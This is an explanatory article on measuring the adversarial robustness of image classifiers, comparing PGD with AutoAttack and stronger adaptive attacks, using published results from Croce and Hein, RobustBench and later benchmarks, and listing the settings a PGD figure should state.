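Square Attack changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps a change if it brings the network closer to an error. It doesn't use gradients, so a defence can't stop it by masking them. It is usually weaker than gradient-based attacks where gradients work well. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it left 53.10% accuracy, compared with 44.28% for targeted APGD.

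AutoAttack leaves the evaluator nothing to tune, so a badly chosen step size can't inflate the result. But it needs much more computation than PGD. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng et al., 2022) reports about 47 million forward passes and 12 million backward passes for AutoAttack on one robust CIFAR-10 network, almost 60 times as many backward passes as PGD-20 needs for the same 10,000 images. A weak network takes much less computation, because AutoAttack stops working on an image once an attack succeeds, and most of a weak network's images reach that point early.

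### The re-evaluation of 49 networks

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, retraining some from the published code when the original network wasn't available. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for all but one network. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight.

The exception was a CIFAR-10 network on which a very long PGD run was as good a test as AutoAttack. The network's accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack, just above the 52.81% in the published evaluation, which used a version of PGD with 200 steps from each of 180 starts, or 36,000 gradients per image.

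The published accuracies came from many different attacks, some of them run on only part of the test set, so these differences don't measure the error of PGD alone. AutoAttack's first component, APGD with cross-entropy, allows a cleaner comparison. Croce and Hein's results include 25 CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. On 16 of them, this component left accuracy less than 5 points above the full AutoAttack result, and the median difference over all 25 was 3 points. On seven, the difference was between 13 and 90 points. One network kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under the targeted version. These networks aren't a random sample, but on this evidence cross-entropy attacks estimate robust accuracy closely for most networks and greatly overestimate it for a sizeable minority.

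The other attacks had serious failures too.

| Attack | Networks where it alone beat the published figure | Largest shortfall from the best single attack |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD | 45 of 49 | Under 12 points |
| FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

Targeted APGD was usually the strongest of the four attacks on the colour datasets. On MNIST, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the strongest on eight of the nine networks and tied for strongest on the other. It left 88.56% accuracy on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had helped to make PGD the standard, while both versions of APGD left 90.57%. The hardest PGD test in the original paper, with 2,000 gradients per image, had left 89.3%.

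Networks with random components need a modified version of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step, dropped FAB and gave Square Attack fewer queries. They tested nine such networks and found that accuracy was lower than published for all nine, and more than 10 points lower for seven.

For a few networks, a proven lower bound on robust accuracy limits how far AutoAttack's estimate can be from the true value. One certified MNIST network has a verified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack's estimate is at most 0.64 points too high. Accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy was 95.32%, which is at least 1.36 points too high, given the AutoAttack result. RobustBench lists a certified CIFAR-10 network with a proven accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%. Both networks were trained with methods that make verification easier,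 so AutoAttack may be less accurate on PGD-trained networks, which are the ones it is mostly used to evaluate.

### A ranking that reverses

PGD's uneven errors matter most when someone uses it to choose between networks. The table compares Zhang and Xu's adversarial interpolation network, on which PGD failed badly in the earlier tests, with a network that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra unlabelled images and one from Mądry and colleagues. All the figures are from Croce and Hein.

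| Network | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

When PGD uses only the cross-entropy loss, Zhang and Xu's network is almost 10 points more accurate than Carmon and colleagues' and almost 27 points more accurate than Mądry and colleagues'. Under AutoAttack it comes last, 23 points behind Carmon and colleagues' network and nearly 8 behind Mądry and colleagues'. Ranking the three by PGD accuracy therefore puts the network with the most known adversarial examples first.

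This order would be wrong if AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples for more than 23% of the test images on Carmon and colleagues' network. That is very unlikely, because Liu and colleagues later attacked the same network with a stronger method and lowered its accuracy by only 0.11 points.

On Mądry and colleagues' network, PGD accuracy was only slightly too high. The published accuracy in the table is 3 points above AutoAttack's, and the 45.8% in the original paper is less than 2 points above it. The MultiTargeted attack had reduced accuracy to 44.03% a year before AutoAttack reduced it to 44.04%. The agreement between these two attacks suggests that few adversarial examples remain for attacks of this kind to find, although both follow differences between logits and could miss the same examples.

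### What researchers report now

RobustBench adopted AutoAttack in 2020 to standardise its evaluations. Its leaderboard restricts the kinds of defence it accepts, because a fixed set of attacks can't evaluate every design reliably. It lists each network's clean accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy and lowest accuracy under any known attack, and ranks networks by the last of these.

In April 2026, a wide residual network from Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list at 8/255. They trained it with 300 million synthetic images, and its accuracy was 73.71% under attack and 93.68% without an attack. The leading network in late 2020 had an accuracy of 65.87% under attack. Carmon and colleagues' network now ranks 36th, Mądry and colleagues' 79th, and Zhang and Xu's 89th.

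A different model sometimes comes first in other tables. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls MeanSparse, a modification of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the most robust model, with 75.28%. That is the highest AutoAttack accuracy on the list, but a different attack lowered the model's accuracy to 73.10%, so MeanSparse ranks second.

Bunzel says that reports on new defences usually give clean accuracy and accuracy under a standard attack such as AutoAttack. He objects that neither number shows how much clean accuracy was lost by adding the defence. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the listed robust networks have a mean clean accuracy 7.6 points below that of undefended networks with the same or a related architecture.

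Papers on training methods often report accuracy under several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100, a Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, and calls AutoAttack the evaluation that researchers widely consider most reliable. For EMFF, an earlier defence in its comparison, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 62.29% under FGSM to 53.92% under PGD-20, 51.75% under PGD-100 and 49.10% under AutoAttack. The FGSM and PGD results allow comparison with older papers that have no AutoAttack result. The PGD results also provide a rough check, since a network whose PGD accuracy is far above its AutoAttack accuracy probably has gradients that mislead PGD.

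FGSM now appears mostly as one of these extra columns, where it needs only one gradient per image. Some studies still report PGD alone. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos used it in 2025 on models that answer questions about pictures, because they regarded it as the standard benchmark attack. AutoAttack would have needed changes to work on their models, since it is designed for classifiers with a fixed list of classes, and its targeted logit-ratio loss requires at least four classes. Durgule used PGD in 2026 because the study was about the path of a PGD run, and a combined score from four attacks has no single path to record.

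These reasons don't apply to most image classifiers. A paper that claims a new defence is robust but reports only PGD accuracy leaves out AutoAttack, which anybody can download and run.

### How much the choice of software matters

The same attack can give different results in different software libraries. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, allowing each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Its optimality score compares the perturbations an attack finds with the smallest found by any attack in the benchmark, so an attack that always matched the smallest would score 100%.

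For perturbations with a limit on each pixel, targeted APGD scored 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and ordinary APGD 97.5%. The basic iterative method came third with 94.6%, and the best version of PGD came fourth. FGSM scored 62.9% and was among the five worst. No attack reached 100%, which supports Croce and Hein's decision to combine several.

Those scores depend on the implementation. APGD scored 97.5% with its designers' own code and 77.5% in a library called ART. Cinà and colleagues found that ART starts the attack from five random points by default where the original uses one, so it uses up its allowed passes sooner. On ImageNet, however, the original code scored only 39.1%, against 97% for the version in AdvLib, another library. The original used cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib used the logit-ratio loss.

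These scores cover a range of budgets, so a 20-point gap does not imply a 20-point gap in accuracy at 8/255. They do show that "APGD" or "PGD" alone does not fully describe a test. Many implementations also return only the last point they visited, even when the network had already misclassified an earlier one.

### Attacks stronger than AutoAttack

AutoAttack accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and later attacks have lowered it. Liu and colleagues' Adaptive Auto Attack first moves each image in a direction that changes the logits, then runs PGD from there. The directions are random in the first round, and later rounds favour the kinds that led to adversarial examples on the network being attacked. In each round, the attack also stops working on a few more of the images with the lowest loss and uses the saved steps on images that look easier to break.

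This method left lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47 networks in their main comparison, with about a tenth of the forward passes, but the average improvement was only 0.1 points. Even on Zhang and Xu's network, accuracy fell only from 36.45% to 36.21%. For ordinary networks, AutoAttack seems to be close to the limit of what general-purpose gradient attacks can find. The two methods have much in common, so the small gap is weaker evidence about adversarial examples that need a different kind of search.

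An attack designed for one defence can be much stronger. Croce and colleagues invite such attacks on RobustBench entries, partly to stop researchers from adapting new defences to AutoAttack. A later attack on MeanSparse shows why this matters. MeanSparse adds an operator to a network that someone else has trained, removing small variations around the average value of each internal feature. The operator has no useful derivative in places, which shatters the gradients, so the attack ran APGD with an approximate derivative. Athalye and colleagues had used the same remedy against thermometer encoding.

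| Original network | Lowest known accuracy without MeanSparse | AutoAttack accuracy with MeanSparse | Lowest known accuracy with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network from 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network from 2023 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The first two rows come from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list and the last from its CIFAR-100 list. AutoAttack showed an improvement of 1 to 2 points in every case, and the adapted attack turned each improvement into a small loss. This removes the evidence that MeanSparse makes networks more robust. It doesn't prove that MeanSparse makes them less robust, because nobody has proved that the original networks keep the accuracy in the first column against stronger attacks.

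The error was larger for a defence that adds a neural differential equation to an existing network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, which would place it fourth on the current CIFAR-10 list. Adversarial examples computed with APGD on the underlying network lowered this to 64.20%, below the 66.56% that the underlying network achieves on its own, and the defence now ranks 16th. This simple transfer attack exposed the error because the attacker knew which network the defence was built on.

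AutoAttack had already lowered the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%. Running parts of AutoAttack for longer, with one run of APGD and 30 runs of Square Attack, lowered it to 7.40%. RobustBench has a column that flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable, and an evaluator who sees that flag should design an attack for the defence in question.

### Other kinds of perturbation

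All these percentages are for perturbations within an l-infinity ball, which limits the change to each colour value. A common alternative limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, usually to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Neither ball contains the other. A perturbation of length 0.5 can change a single colour value by 0.5, about 16 times what the 8/255 budget allows, and a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has a length of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit. Robustness throughout the l-infinity ball around an image guarantees correct answers only for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 8/255, or 0.031.

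The evidence on whether networks can resist perturbations absent from their training is discouraging. An attack that uses no gradients had already shown that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is brittle under a Euclidean limit. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness on leading CIFAR-10 models, using perturbations with several different limits as well as spatial and other changes. It also cites MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could choose the worst type for each model.

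Talluri's own figure comes from a single-author preprint and needs independent confirmation. MultiRobustBench is stronger support, but its worst case includes perturbations very different from those researchers usually claim robustness to. It shows that a good l-infinity result is a poor guide to robustness in general, but most PGD papers make a narrower claim than general robustness.

PGD's strength also depends on the norm. In Cinà and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, one version of PGD was among the five worst attacks when the limit applied to the sum of all pixel changes. For Euclidean limits, APGD was among the best attacks. Croce and Hein found that the choice of loss made little difference under a Euclidean limit, where AutoAttack lowered the published accuracies of their five CIFAR-10 networks by only 0.09 to 3.92 points.

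### Where PGD accuracy is enough

Low PGD accuracy is enough to show that a network isn't robust, because a stronger attack could only lower the accuracy further. It therefore makes sense to run PGD first and to run AutoAttack, which takes more computation, only if the PGD accuracy is high.

PGD also works well for monitoring training, where the goal is to notice a sudden change in one network. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained an 18-layer residual network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy under ten-step PGD after every epoch. In one epoch, this accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5%. A bias of several points in PGD accuracy would not have hidden that fall. Pan's training method also monitors this accuracy, and replaces the current weights with their running average when it drops too far below its earlier best.

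The number of steps still matters, because an attack with too few can miss a failure during training. During the collapse, accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD broke nearly every image. Three such steps can move a pixel by only 6/255, which is less than the budget, but that limit can't explain why accuracy rose. Pan attributes the rise to gradient masking.

Pan also uses PGD-10 to decide which epoch's weights to keep, then reports AutoAttack accuracy for the final network. The validation set has 1,000 images, so an accuracy near 45% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the epoch with the highest accuracy will be ahead partly by chance. That much error is acceptable when choosing an epoch, but the published figure should come from other images and a stronger attack.

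Comparing similar adversarially trained networks is a riskier use, though it can work well. Liu and colleagues ran PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss on 35 CIFAR-10 networks, using 25 steps from each of four starts. On 30 of these networks, PGD accuracy was less than 3 points above AutoAttack accuracy. Whenever one of those 30 led another by more than 1.3 points under PGD, it also led under AutoAttack. Smaller leads were less reliable. One network was half a point ahead of another under PGD but almost 2 points behind it under AutoAttack.

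On the other five networks, PGD accuracy was between 6 and 51 points too high. Zhang and Xu's network had 66.72% accuracy under PGD, the second highest of the 35, but was among the weakest under AutoAttack. Nobody could have ruled out these five from their PGD accuracy, and all came from papers that presented them as robust.

Adversarial training alone therefore doesn't make two networks similar enough to compare by PGD accuracy. If they also share an architecture, a training loss and a labelling method, and differ only in something like the learning rate, PGD will probably err by about the same amount on both. Even then, the error can differ. Talluri cites work by Li and colleagues showing that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients at some settings of its batch size, learning rate and loss weight. Label smoothing also inflated PGD accuracy in the earlier tests.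 Running AutoAttack on one or two of the networks takes little compute and helps check that the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is stable before relying on PGD for the rest.

### What to state with a PGD figure

The settings change PGD accuracy enough that a bare percentage can't be checked or compared. A reader needs to know the following.

| Setting | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Norm and budget | The balls differ, and some papers use 0.031 (about 7.9/255) where others use 8/255 |
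| Number of steps and step size | Together they limit how far a pixel can move, and a three-step attack can miss a complete collapse |
| Number of starts, and whether they are random | One unlucky start can end at a low maximum |
| Loss | Cross-entropy can fail on networks where a logit difference works |
| Which points count | An attack may have succeeded at an earlier step and returned a later point that fails |
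| Library and version | Default losses and restarts differ between implementations |
| Number of test images, and how the authors chose the weights | A small sample adds noise, and choosing the best epoch on the same images inflates the result |

A paper can state all of this in one line, for example "l-infinity, 8/255, 50 steps of 2/255, ten random starts, cross-entropy, success at any step, all 10,000 test images", followed by the name of the library. If the PGD accuracy is meant to support a claim that a defence works, the paper should also report the AutoAttack accuracy and the result of any attack designed for that defence.
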